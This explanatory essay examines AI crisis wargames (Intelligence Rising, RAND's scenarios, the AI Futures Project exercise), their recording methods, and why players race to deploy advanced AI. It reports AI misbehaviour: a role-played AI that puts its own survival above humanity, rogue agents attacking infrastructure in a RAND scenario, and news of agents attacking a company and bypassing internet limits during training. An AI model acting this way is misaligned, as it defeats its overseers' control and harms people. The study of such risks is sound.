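# Recurring patterns in AI crisis wargames

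## What the games are and how their results are recorded

An AI crisis wargame is a role-playing exercise about the arrival, misuse or loss of control of advanced AI. People play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. Over a few hours, they make decisions in turns and learn after each turn what has happened.

Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers, and by the 1960s analysts were using them to simulate nuclear catastrophes. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sizes of game. In a decision game, which lasts an hour or two, participants respond to a written prompt and discuss their answers. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play. A full-scale wargame takes months to plan, needs a large staff of facilitators and notetakers, and can run for more than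 a week. Three series of AI games are tabletop exercises: Intelligence Rising, which academics in Britain and the United States developed; the "Day After" games from the American research organisation RAND; and an exercise by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit.

Many people define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In the RAND report *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to particular crises, because the possible effects are too large and too unclear to legislate for in advance. A game lets researchers watch people work through such a crisis and note which facts they look for and which powers they try to use, though it does not measure how likely the crisis is.

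A facilitator runs each game, tells players what has happened and usually adjudicates, which means deciding the results of their actions. If a government team orders a cyberattack on a rival's data centre, for example, a written rule, a roll of the dice or the facilitator's judgement can determine whether it succeeds. Some wargames give adjudication to a separate group, called a white cell, so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of steering the game. A win condition is the stated goal that counts as success for a team. Players who have one tend to pursue it, so anyone reading the results needs to know what it was.

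Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. A misaligned system may still be under control if its operators notice the problem and can switch it off. Loss of control varies in severity, from an incident that people contain with heavy losses to one they can never reverse.

### Intelligence Rising

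*Intelligence Rising* grew out of an unstructured role-play in July 2017 at two university institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CSER's page on the game traces the idea to a three-person session that "did not end well". The game got its first full set of rules at a design workshop in 2019, and its designers built an online edition in 2020 because of the pandemic. They later ran that edition in person too, with players using laptops or phones.

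Players usually divide into four teams, two representing states, typically China and the United States, and two representing technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of the companies. On a state team, one player might be an elected leader and another that leader's adviser on AI. On a company team, one player might be the chief executive and the rest the executive team.

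Each turn begins with the teams conferring separately. Each team chooses up to two "policy actions", which it describes in its own words, such as passing a new law, offering a treaty, or trying to hire away a rival's researchers or steal its software. The limit forces teams to prioritize, since a government that uses both actions on a trade dispute has none left for regulating AI. Each team also decides where to put its research effort, and it can keep its policy actions or its research secret from the other teams. All teams commit before they know what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, dealing with secret moves in private.

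Every team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. The scores influence what the team's actions achieve, and those actions in turn change the scores. Dice settle some outcomes, according to the preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Much still depends on the facilitator, because no rulebook can anticipate every action that players invent. The facilitators acknowledge that they differed on some important matters, such as how to resolve an attempt to nationalise a company.

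Teams use research effort to move up a technology tree, a chart showing which advances lead to others. The online edition has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels. The top level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its two forms are AGI, which in this game means a single system that acts in pursuit of goals, and "Comprehensive AI Services", a broad collection of more specialised systems that together cover the same range of tasks.

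As teams progress, AI applications generate "concerns", harmful side effects that teams can use their actions to reduce. The online edition also gave each team formal win conditions and added conditions under which all teams lose. Two other rules directly affect what tends to happen late in a game. The safety roll uses dice to determine whether a deployed advanced system is safe. In the optional defection check, the facilitator secretly asks each party to a treaty whether it complies or cheats.

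Each turn covers two years of game time. A session often lasts five to seven turns, or ten to fourteen game years, and takes about four hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the team had tried hard to shorten it without success, although an abbreviated version takes about three hours.

### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND's format is shorter and much more tightly scripted. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation, and face a crisis that RAND's researchers wrote beforehand. It is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and politics, technology and known weaknesses in national defences stay as they are today unless the scenario specifies a change.

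In many of the games, the players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that debates a crisis and recommends a course of action to the President. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. A player acting as Treasury Secretary, for example, represents the Treasury's interests but does not have to imitate any real Secretary. In other games, the players have no assigned post and draw on their own professional experience.

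In the first turn, a subject-matter expert briefs the players, using fictional intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads the players through a discussion of their goals, their options, and the possible consequences of each option. In the second turn, the expert reports new developments, usually bad ones, and the group repeats the discussion. At the end, the facilitator asks players to review their first-turn choices given what they now know. Some sessions add a "backcasting" exercise, in which players consider what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

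The Robot Insurgency scenario, the subject of the report by Smith and colleagues, is an example of this design. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. After a week of game time, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, that they are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and that their motives are unknown.

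The second briefing is part of the prepared scenario, whatever the players recommended in the first turn, so this format needs little adjudication. There is no rival team, and Smith and colleagues describe no win condition. The players produce an argument among colleagues about what to tell the President.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until, by the end of 2027, they far exceed human ability. According to the project's *About Us* page, its exercise begins partway through that scenario, in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project chose that moment because it considers the scenario much less predictable from then on. It expects no major government intervention before April 2027, but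 expects governments to consider extreme measures afterwards.

Eight to 14 people play for about four hours, each as a character with some influence over AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes joining a session of about a dozen players. Others played a US President and a White House chief of staff, and one man represented the whole community of AI safety organisations. Each round lasted 30 minutes and stood for a few months, with AI abilities growing at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts.

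Adler was the AI player, the human participant who chooses the AI system's actions. He first rolled dice to determine his character's values. The result was an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good whenever the two conflicted. The character then became more capable every round, including at training its successors. Adler points out that this setup is limited because he is not a superintelligence, and a real one would presumably make better plans.

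Other groups also run modified versions of the exercise. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a session that moves the start to January 2028 and opens with an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles are the US government, an AI company's leadership and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else in the world, adjudicates contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. The organisers tell players to act as their characters realistically would, given their knowledge and incentives.

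The design is somewhat circular. The project drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, with hundreds of participants, when it wrote AI 2027, and the published scenario now supplies the opening situation and the pace of progress for new games. If a later session unfolds much as AI 2027 does, that is weak evidence for the scenario, because the players started from it.

### What each series writes down

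Intelligence Rising has the most carefully described record of the three, but even that record relies largely on memory. The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form after each game with the date, the group, any rule changes, and the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also used the form to rate how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements between states or companies, military threats, espionage and competition for research talent. They completed it for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client, with similar information, for about a quarter of the games.

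The study's findings come from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They had run 20, 19 and 15 games, some jointly. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator a refresher document with the forms from only that facilitator's games. Each then worked alone to list answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviour. Saeri then led a structured session in which the three put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and agreed on a label for each group. The 2024 preprint sets out twelve such groups of recurring events.

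Separate lists are a sensible precaution against one person dominating the session, but they don't make the three facilitators independent witnesses, since, as they acknowledge, they had been sharing lessons from their games for years. Time is another difficulty, because a facilitator trying to recall an undocumented game from autumn 2020 would have been looking back almost four years. When the study describes something as happening in "most games", the phrase reflects the considered impression of experienced people, not a count. The 43 games also exclude those that used a "policy tree", a mechanic the designers introduced in 2023 to reflect newer research on governing advanced AI.

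CSER's other evaluation methods include surveys of players before and after the game and observation during play. These methods are better suited to showing what players learned than what their teams did.

During a RAND game, a dedicated notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who were in the room later compare the notes from several runs of one scenario. To produce an after-action report, they sort the material under three headings: the issues the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, they wished somebody had written. The report on Robot Insurgency covers four runs over two months from spring 2025, during which the scenario changed slightly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is a similar report on a scenario called Two Moonshots.

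Notes taken during the exercises are better evidence than recollection, and the Robot Insurgency report sometimes gives counts, such as that players discussed the public's reaction in two of the four exercises. But the three headings shape what the notes contain. Notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans, including those that players only imply, so every report will contain a list of them. The notes also record what players said they would recommend, though nobody had to carry out the recommendations or face an opponent's reply.

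RAND has also published broader syntheses. *Infinite Potential*, a report on economic and societal impacts, draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 in two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Another synthesis draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026 in five scenarios, including "Business and Civil Society". Because the periods also overlap, the same game may appear in both reports, so adding the two figures to get 52 would probably count some games twice.

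The larger economic synthesis used a different method. Notetakers used a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the findings, and RAND then reviewed the output for accuracy and completeness. Phrases such as "nearly every game" in that report therefore depend on the notes, the tool and the review. The published reports also cover only some of the simulations, which number in the hundreds according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

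The AI Futures Project appears to have published no systematic record of its games, such as a list of sessions, a table of outcomes or an account of how notes were taken. Its website has only a short description, which mentions more than 30 runs. Most of them ended with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Cyberattacks occurred in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few. Individual players such as Adler have written vivid accounts of sessions they attended. These are useful for understanding how the game feels to one player, but players who write about a session may well be those who had a striking one.

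The formats also limit what each series can reveal. RAND's players all sit on the same side of the crisis, so nobody in the room can race them to a new technology or cheat them on a treaty. Evidence about those things has to come mainly from the two games with rival players. With that reservation, organisers and participants report five recurring patterns:

- Players race to build and deploy advanced AI before anyone has settled whether it is safe.
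- International agreements come late, and players often break them.
- Governments take over AI companies, form partnerships with them or defer to them.
- Players learn late that an AI system is out of control.
- Players treat the AI as a tool and give little thought to goals it might have of its own.

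## Three explanations for the patterns

People who run or study wargames offer three explanations for patterns like these. Players may be responding to incentives that real governments and companies also face. The pattern may instead be a design effect, meaning that the game's rules, scenario, players or facilitators produced it. Or the game may have put players in a situation nobody has prepared for, in which case whatever they found missing is worth knowing about even if that situation never arises.

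### Real incentives

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who facilitate Intelligence Rising, argue that incentives explain the patterns. Advanced AI, they say, could bring its owners so much money, power and control that every powerful actor will be tempted to see its development as a race. An actor in a race tends to neglect shared dangers that only cooperation can reduce. They compare the problem with climate change, where cooperation would clearly help but governments find it very hard.

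An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when everyone understands the danger. Suppose two companies are competing to deploy an advanced AI system. The first to deploy will earn $100 billion and the other will earn nothing. If both stop to run safety tests, or both skip them, each has an even chance of coming first and can expect to earn $50 billion. If only one skips them, it is certain to win. Each company therefore expects to earn more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does.

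The facilitators add that an early lead tends to grow. Talented researchers want to work with each other at the laboratory making the most exciting advances, and the richest companies compete to buy as many AI chips as they can. A government may also see the deployment of a rival's AI as a threat to its own existence if it expects the system to give the rival a decisive advantage, and may feel justified in attacking first.

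After several years of running the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that changing decision-makers' incentives is crucial, and that informing and lobbying them is not enough. In the example, teaching the companies about safety would make no difference, because neither skipped the tests out of ignorance. A fine of more than $50 billion for skipping them would make testing the better choice for both.

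At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The facilitators think this made the players' actions more realistic. If people who know the risks well still race, ignorance of those risks is a poor explanation for the racing.

Some support for the incentives view comes from work without human players. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of mathematical games and works out each side's most likely actions and payoffs. He then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous technology, and argues that they could create conditions for cooperation.

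Suppose that, in the example of the two companies, an untested system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs each company $200 billion, an expected loss of $60 billion. A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them can now expect $40 billion, less than the $50 billion it would get if both ran them. But a company that expects its rival to skip the tests will still skip them too, since it faces the same risk of disaster either way and might at least come first. Shared danger makes cooperation possible here, but only if each company trusts the other to run the tests.

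This kind of model depends on the payoffs its author chooses, much as a wargame depends on its rules, but it removes the facilitator and the players' personalities as possible causes.

### Design effects

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, gives a general account of how games mislead. He uses the term "game artifacts" for defects in a simulation that corrupt its causes and effects. If an umpire looks up the result of a battle in the wrong table, for example, every later decision rests on a false outcome. Careless or capricious play is another artifact, which is harder to detect because wargames assume that players are trying to win. Rubel also warns that people have little incentive to criticise a game in which somebody has invested heavily.

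The design of an AI wargame usually influences the results less obviously than a wrong table would. Some of the best evidence comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who say they designed their game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. When governments in the game struggle to keep up, the players are partly acting out that assumption.

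The designers also made technology advance faster than their median forecasts. They wanted players to consider that progress might be quicker than expected, and a shorter timeline kept the political world familiar. They now think the faster pace was surprisingly accurate. Even so, it makes any slow institution look worse, whatever the people in it decide.

Win conditions affect play more directly. State teams in Intelligence Rising often try to build up soft, hard or cyber power because all three count towards winning. The facilitators call the game "implicitly zero sum", meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss even though no rule requires it. Teams that compete may therefore simply be playing the game well.

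The choice of players matters too. Organisers recruited groups for Intelligence Rising largely by word of mouth, and the players tended to be younger, well-educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. Such players may already know the standard story of an AI race and act it out, so their expertise could make play more realistic or more predictable. The facilitators also found many players much more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, so the "Chinese government" in a game may reflect what Europeans and Americans believe about China.

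Of the three explanations, the facilitator's judgement applies most widely. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual methods of adjudication become unreliable when a game deals with a novel problem on which there is little experience or data. He attributes this to treating adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are "dominant players", and to treating players' choices as the game's main output.

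Advanced AI is a novel problem of this kind. Suppose a government team proposes that inspectors visit every large data centre. Nobody has run such a scheme, so the facilitator must guess whether the inspectors would catch a cheat. A facilitator who thinks inspections are hopeless will let the cheating succeed, and the players will probably trust the next treaty less. If the notes recorded only the players' choices, this would look like a finding about distrust between states.

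*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, makes the most direct recent argument about goals. It describes a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed states, with AI models as the players. The models began fighting with nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit goal, so League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives.

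League and Dawson present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that a few runs cannot settle it. Their games also differed in two ways from those in an earlier study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, which found much more escalation. Their models began without an assigned goal and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

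Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a rival explanation for the models' behaviour in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. They attribute escalation to the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and deterrence than about how to step back. They also warn that games played entirely by AI models provide data about the models, not about human behaviour. League and Dawson's result therefore cannot show why people act as they do in Intelligence Rising, though researchers could use the same method, changing a goal, in games with human players.

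League and Dawson think wargames give human players a strong bias towards action that real life does not, and this observation applies directly here. A real government can go months without doing anything about AI, but a team with two policy actions available each turn will probably use both.

### Gaps in preparation

RAND's researchers use their games to find out what a government would lack in a crisis. "The goal is not prediction but preparedness," writes Rich Girven of RAND, who describes 52 games across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours.

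Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has yet seen AGI and that experts disagree about what it is. Even so, what players find missing in a game can guide preparation. Questions they cannot answer can become research topics, tools they wish they had can become possible investments, and officials can write the plans they need. For example, if a player acting as Energy Secretary asks which power stations can run without a network connection and nobody knows, the government can find out now.

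Rubel's theory supports this use of games. He argues that a wargame can never be truly predictive, because real conflicts depend on thousands of chance events outside any decision-maker's control. At best, its results are "indicative", meaning they suggest what could happen and which causes might lead to which effects.

But Rubel gives examples of games that taught people something more definite. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. The agency needed to know this whether or not the disaster in the game was likely. In another game, participants found that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault in the scenario.

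RAND's reports follow this approach across very different crises. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists needs that include better biological surveillance, early warning systems and stronger intelligence work. The list could help a health agency even if it considers the scenario improbable. But the list isn't evidence that the scenario is more probable than the agency thinks, because RAND's researchers chose the crisis before anyone played.

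The scenario can also influence which gaps players notice. If the first briefing leaves out who carried out an attack, players will ask for better ways to identify attackers. The need may be real, but the omission ensured that it would come up.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations could each account for different patterns. Incentives might explain why companies hurry, a rule about the final turn might explain why a game ends in violence, and a lack of planning might explain why officials respond badly to an unfamiliar threat.

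Incentives and design can also explain the same pattern. Suppose company teams race to build AGI when a game rewards them for being first, and stop racing when the designers remove the reward. The reward caused the racing in that game, but the designers probably included it because they believe that real companies want to be first. If the designers are right, the rule copied a real incentive, and the experiment supports the view that behaviour follows incentives. Changing a rule can show what motivates the players, but we need evidence from outside the game to find out whether real companies and governments have the same motive.

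If real incentives cause a pattern, it should survive changes of rules, players and organisers, and it should also appear in what companies and governments do. Repeating one game many times is not enough to show this. League and Dawson compare running the same AI model over and over with weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. The same applies to 43 games that share rules and three facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves want other teams to develop and run AI games so that they can compare results. Such a comparison is more convincing when the teams began with different ideas about AI. If Gruetzemacher and colleagues are right about incentives, teaching players about the risks should also change their behaviour less than changing what they stand to gain or lose.

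If a game's design causes a pattern, changing the relevant rule or goal and nothing else should make the pattern vanish or reverse. If the pattern only weakens, that rule or goal explains only part of it. League and Dawson propose such a test for AI players, using a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model. The researchers would vary whether the game assigns goals and whether players can invent their own moves. Human games are harder to control, because each group brings different experience and most wargames, as Rubel notes, take place only once. Organisers can still run two versions of a game with several groups each.

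If the games only reveal gaps in preparation, separate groups should agree on what is missing but disagree on what to do. Girven says that RAND's games show where experts agree and where their intuitions differ. If every group named different gaps, their answers would mostly reflect who took part. If the groups also agreed on a response, the games would provide something closer to policy advice, unless the facilitator had led them to that response.

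Agreement could still come from the shared briefing, so it needs a further check. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in later runs either a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to trace a cyberattack, or a ready-made plan to criticise. If players still cannot manage the crisis, that capability or plan was less important than earlier groups thought. Researchers can also ask the relevant agencies whether they already have the plan, without having to estimate how likely the crisis is.

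## Players race and deploy before safety is settled

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, no team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the option to delay to the team about to deploy.

This is probably the study's most reliable finding, though it too depends on the facilitators' memories. They might well misjudge how often companies hired away each other's researchers, but at least one of them would probably have remembered a team that stopped at the last moment, because it would have been a striking exception.

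Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games reached a deployment decision, and some ended before that point because one side had gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. When China won the race, players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could before deploying, so waiting longer might have gained them little. The facilitators generally saw more irresponsible behaviour from company teams than from either government, especially in the endgame.

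### How a race builds

Companies that publish all their research almost always end up racing each other, presumably because each can see how close the others are. In most games, governments join in by funding companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the two states race each other directly.

Teams first compete for the researchers, data and computing power that research requires. The game combines these into one score, and players find many ways to raise it. One company might open laboratories in Europe and Africa while another funds university scholarships and recruits through its video games. A government might give AI researchers more visas or invest in chip factories.

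The most serious conflicts of this kind were over computing power. In about a third of the most recent games, it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded to seize the factories of TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker. Losing those chips set American companies back, but such disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.

Companies also favour research that will speed up their later research, which gives them a reason to leave safety work until last. Imagine a company with 10 units of research effort per turn, where each unit it invests in growth adds half a unit to every later turn. If it invests everything, it will have 15 units in the second turn and 22.5 in the third. If its system needs 20 units of safety work, the company can do all of it in the third turn. The plan fails if a rival will be ready to deploy at the end of the second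 turn, because the company then has only 15 units for a 20-unit job, and working on safety leaves it less effort for keeping up with the rival.

Those numbers are invented, but company teams in Intelligence Rising behave similarly. They put most of their effort into basic research to reach the next level sooner. As they approach radically transformative AI, they prepare to deploy it while rushing to work on the safety technologies they skipped and encouraging other teams to work on them too. They also try to avoid bearing the full cost of safety research by persuading governments to fund it or coordinate spending on it.

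Sharing the work of safety research is reasonable in principle. If one company develops a safety method and publishes it, its rivals can use the method and spend their effort on catching up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such free riding is worth tolerating because somebody has to do the work. They also think teams can't leave this coordination until the last moment. A company may have kept its safety research secret to avoid revealing how its systems work. Even if it publishes a method, a rival may not have time to adapt it to a different system.

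Teams race even though they talk about safety often. Company teams spend a good deal of time telling both their own government and the rival one how important it is. In almost every game, at least one team champions AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. The facilitators suspect that some of these teams reflected a player's personal views and that others just wanted soft power. Having a champion often helped, but it did not guarantee a good ending.

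Government teams rarely slow the race for long. Some government players are still working on misinformation and data governance when companies are already pursuing radically transformative AI. In other games, governments take strong action on safety early and then move on to other goals. Global stability, which the game scores out of 10, starts at 7 and in one typical pattern falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The main causes are unaddressed harmful side effects and hostile moves between the United States and China.

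### Theft and attacks by the runner-up

A team that has fallen behind can catch up by stealing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list theft of AI research among the most common events across their games. Thieves take either algorithmic secrets or a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training and the main thing needed to run a copy. A government might break into a foreign company's network or bribe its employees. Because teams can act in secret, the victims often learn of the theft only near the end of the game.

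Theft changes the game most when one bloc leads in research and the other leads in cyber power, a combination the facilitators found surprisingly common in the late game. The research leaders can use an action to pool their cyber power for defence, but the theft may still succeed on a dice roll. If it succeeds while the facilitator is resolving the final turn, a bloc that was clearly behind may be able to deploy too. Sometimes nobody responds and both blocs deploy.

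This is one reason several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. Another is that a company may publish a breakthrough that all its competitors can use at once. In either case, a leader who pauses for more safety tests gives everyone else more time to catch up.

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacks the leader. For example, China and the Chinese company Tencent might discover that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close to the top level, and launch a joint cyberattack to halt its research or at least position themselves to steal the result. Some endgames involve troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games players use nuclear weapons.

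Teams usually attack because they fear what the leader could do with the technology, but concern about safety can also provoke an attack. If two American companies race each other and neglect safety, the Chinese team may decide that the companies' systems are too dangerous to allow. War makes the danger worse because it destroys data centres and safety research, reduces the number of available experts, and gives the survivors a strong reason to deploy in a hurry. The facilitators say military conflict never improved an endgame.

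Careful safety work does not protect the team in the lead from attack. The facilitators often saw strong safety efforts end in failure because a state that was behind started a conflict. Its players wanted to stop a rival's values from becoming permanently dominant, and a well-tested system could make those values dominant just as much as an untested one. A team that takes safety seriously may therefore still deploy quickly, because every extra turn exposes it to theft and attack.

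### Rival advantages in RAND's games

RAND's Cyber Surprise games, which have no technology tree or rival team, help show whether Intelligence Rising's rules produce this behaviour. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes six sessions in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials played the Principals Committee, advising the President.

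In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can analyse and write code and repair its weaknesses. American spies have long relied on such weaknesses to get into Chinese networks. As LING MAO comes online, China repairs them at unprecedented speed and the Americans begin to lose access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies, and disrupt Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to China but does not prove it was responsible.

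Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify risking retaliation.

The players chose much the same remedies as runners-up in Intelligence Rising, and did so without a score to maximise. But the scenario made the argument for speed unusually easy, because RAND's researchers had written a crisis in which American access was vanishing. The briefing itself almost described a "use-it-or-lose-it" situation. The article also gives no count of how many players favoured sabotage or how many groups recommended it.

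The players also had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. Some were therefore willing to risk a conflict without knowing how large the capability gap was.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about attacks of this kind. The game examines when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's progress, and how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they will take. Because a different team designed it, Breakwater could help show whether attacks by the runner-up depend on the rules of Intelligence Rising.

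*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND crisis game that begins with news of a $200 billion Chinese programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims that it has already achieved AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

Players often suggested helping American companies go faster through capital investment, looser energy regulations and access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who believed the first country to achieve AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

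But in Two Moonshots, players' beliefs about safety affected whether they recommended racing. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold China back. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, teams raced even when many of their players knew the risks well.

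The difference might come from the roles, since an adviser to the President can recommend restraint without losing anything, while a player running a company may lose the game by showing restraint. It might also come from the kind of decision, since RAND's players only had to say what they would do. The two sets of games differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

RAND's players found it hard to decide how quickly to adopt AI, even when the subject was the economy. In *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, they worried that adopting it fast enough to keep pace with China could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could reduce the United States' economic and political influence.

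### How much the rules explain

Intelligence Rising encourages racing because it is implicitly zero-sum and lets companies pull ahead unless governments act. The end of the session adds to the pressure because a team on its last turn has no later turns to protect. Some players may also deploy out of curiosity, since they may otherwise go home after four hours without learning what their system would have done.

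Each team that deploys radically transformative AI makes its own safety roll, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not publish the odds, and they acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they decided how safe a system was.

Under this rule, if one team deploys a system with an assumed 80% chance of being safe, the world has an 80% chance of a good ending. If three teams deploy equally good systems, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance of a bad ending rises from 20% to 49%, even though no team has been more careless. To restore the 80% chance of a good ending, each of the three systems would need about a 93% chance of being safe.

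So the rule alone makes races end badly, and even many games with disastrous endings would be little evidence of whether real races are dangerous. The rule might still be realistic if a single uncontrolled system could cause a global catastrophe. But rolling separately for each system also assumes that they fail independently. If all three companies used the same safety method, and it worked either for all of them or for none, the chance of a good ending would stay at 80%.

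The same rule gives a team little reason to delay if the others don't. Suppose one of the three teams could raise its system's chance of being safe from 80% to 95% by waiting. If the other two deployed anyway, the chance that all three systems were safe would rise only from 51% to about 61%, and the team that waited might lose the race. If all three waited and made the same improvement, the chance would rise to about 86%. Even without this calculation, players can see that a team waiting alone risks a lot for a small gain in safety.

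Waiting does not eliminate the risk either. Even when players agree to slow down until they can verify safety with very high confidence, and nobody breaks the agreement, the facilitator typically still rolls a die to decide the ending. A team that expects this roll whatever it does may see less reason to wait.

These features explain part of the pattern, but the rules do not force anyone to race. In some games, players with the same rules and win conditions paused AI development before reaching the top level, to allow time for thorough checks. The facilitators say such pauses often prevented catastrophe but may be less realistic.

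A team that pauses before the top level still has turns left to negotiate, and nobody is about to win. Once a team can deploy, pausing means giving up a victory within reach, often while a rival is about to deploy as well. The games therefore suggest that people can agree to slow down while the decisive technology is some way off, but are very unlikely to hold back once they have it.

The players' backgrounds strengthen that conclusion. In at least 10 of the games, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games were played at effective altruism conferences. If concern about safety were enough to make a team wait, at least one of these groups should have waited.

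### What AI companies did in 2026

Outside the games, OpenAI paused training twice over safety in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

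Later that month, OpenAI faced a decision that looks much more like the one in Intelligence Rising. It shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. OpenAI had strong competitors but decided to wait, which no deploying team in the game had done.

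Some company leaders also wanted the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) shows that his company had also held back a model.

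This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies will always deploy as soon as they can. It is weaker evidence about an endgame, because these companies had much less to lose by waiting. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it still had a leading product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it can release the newer model later if it fixes the problem. Players in the endgame of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, often believe that the first deployment will decide who holds power from then on.

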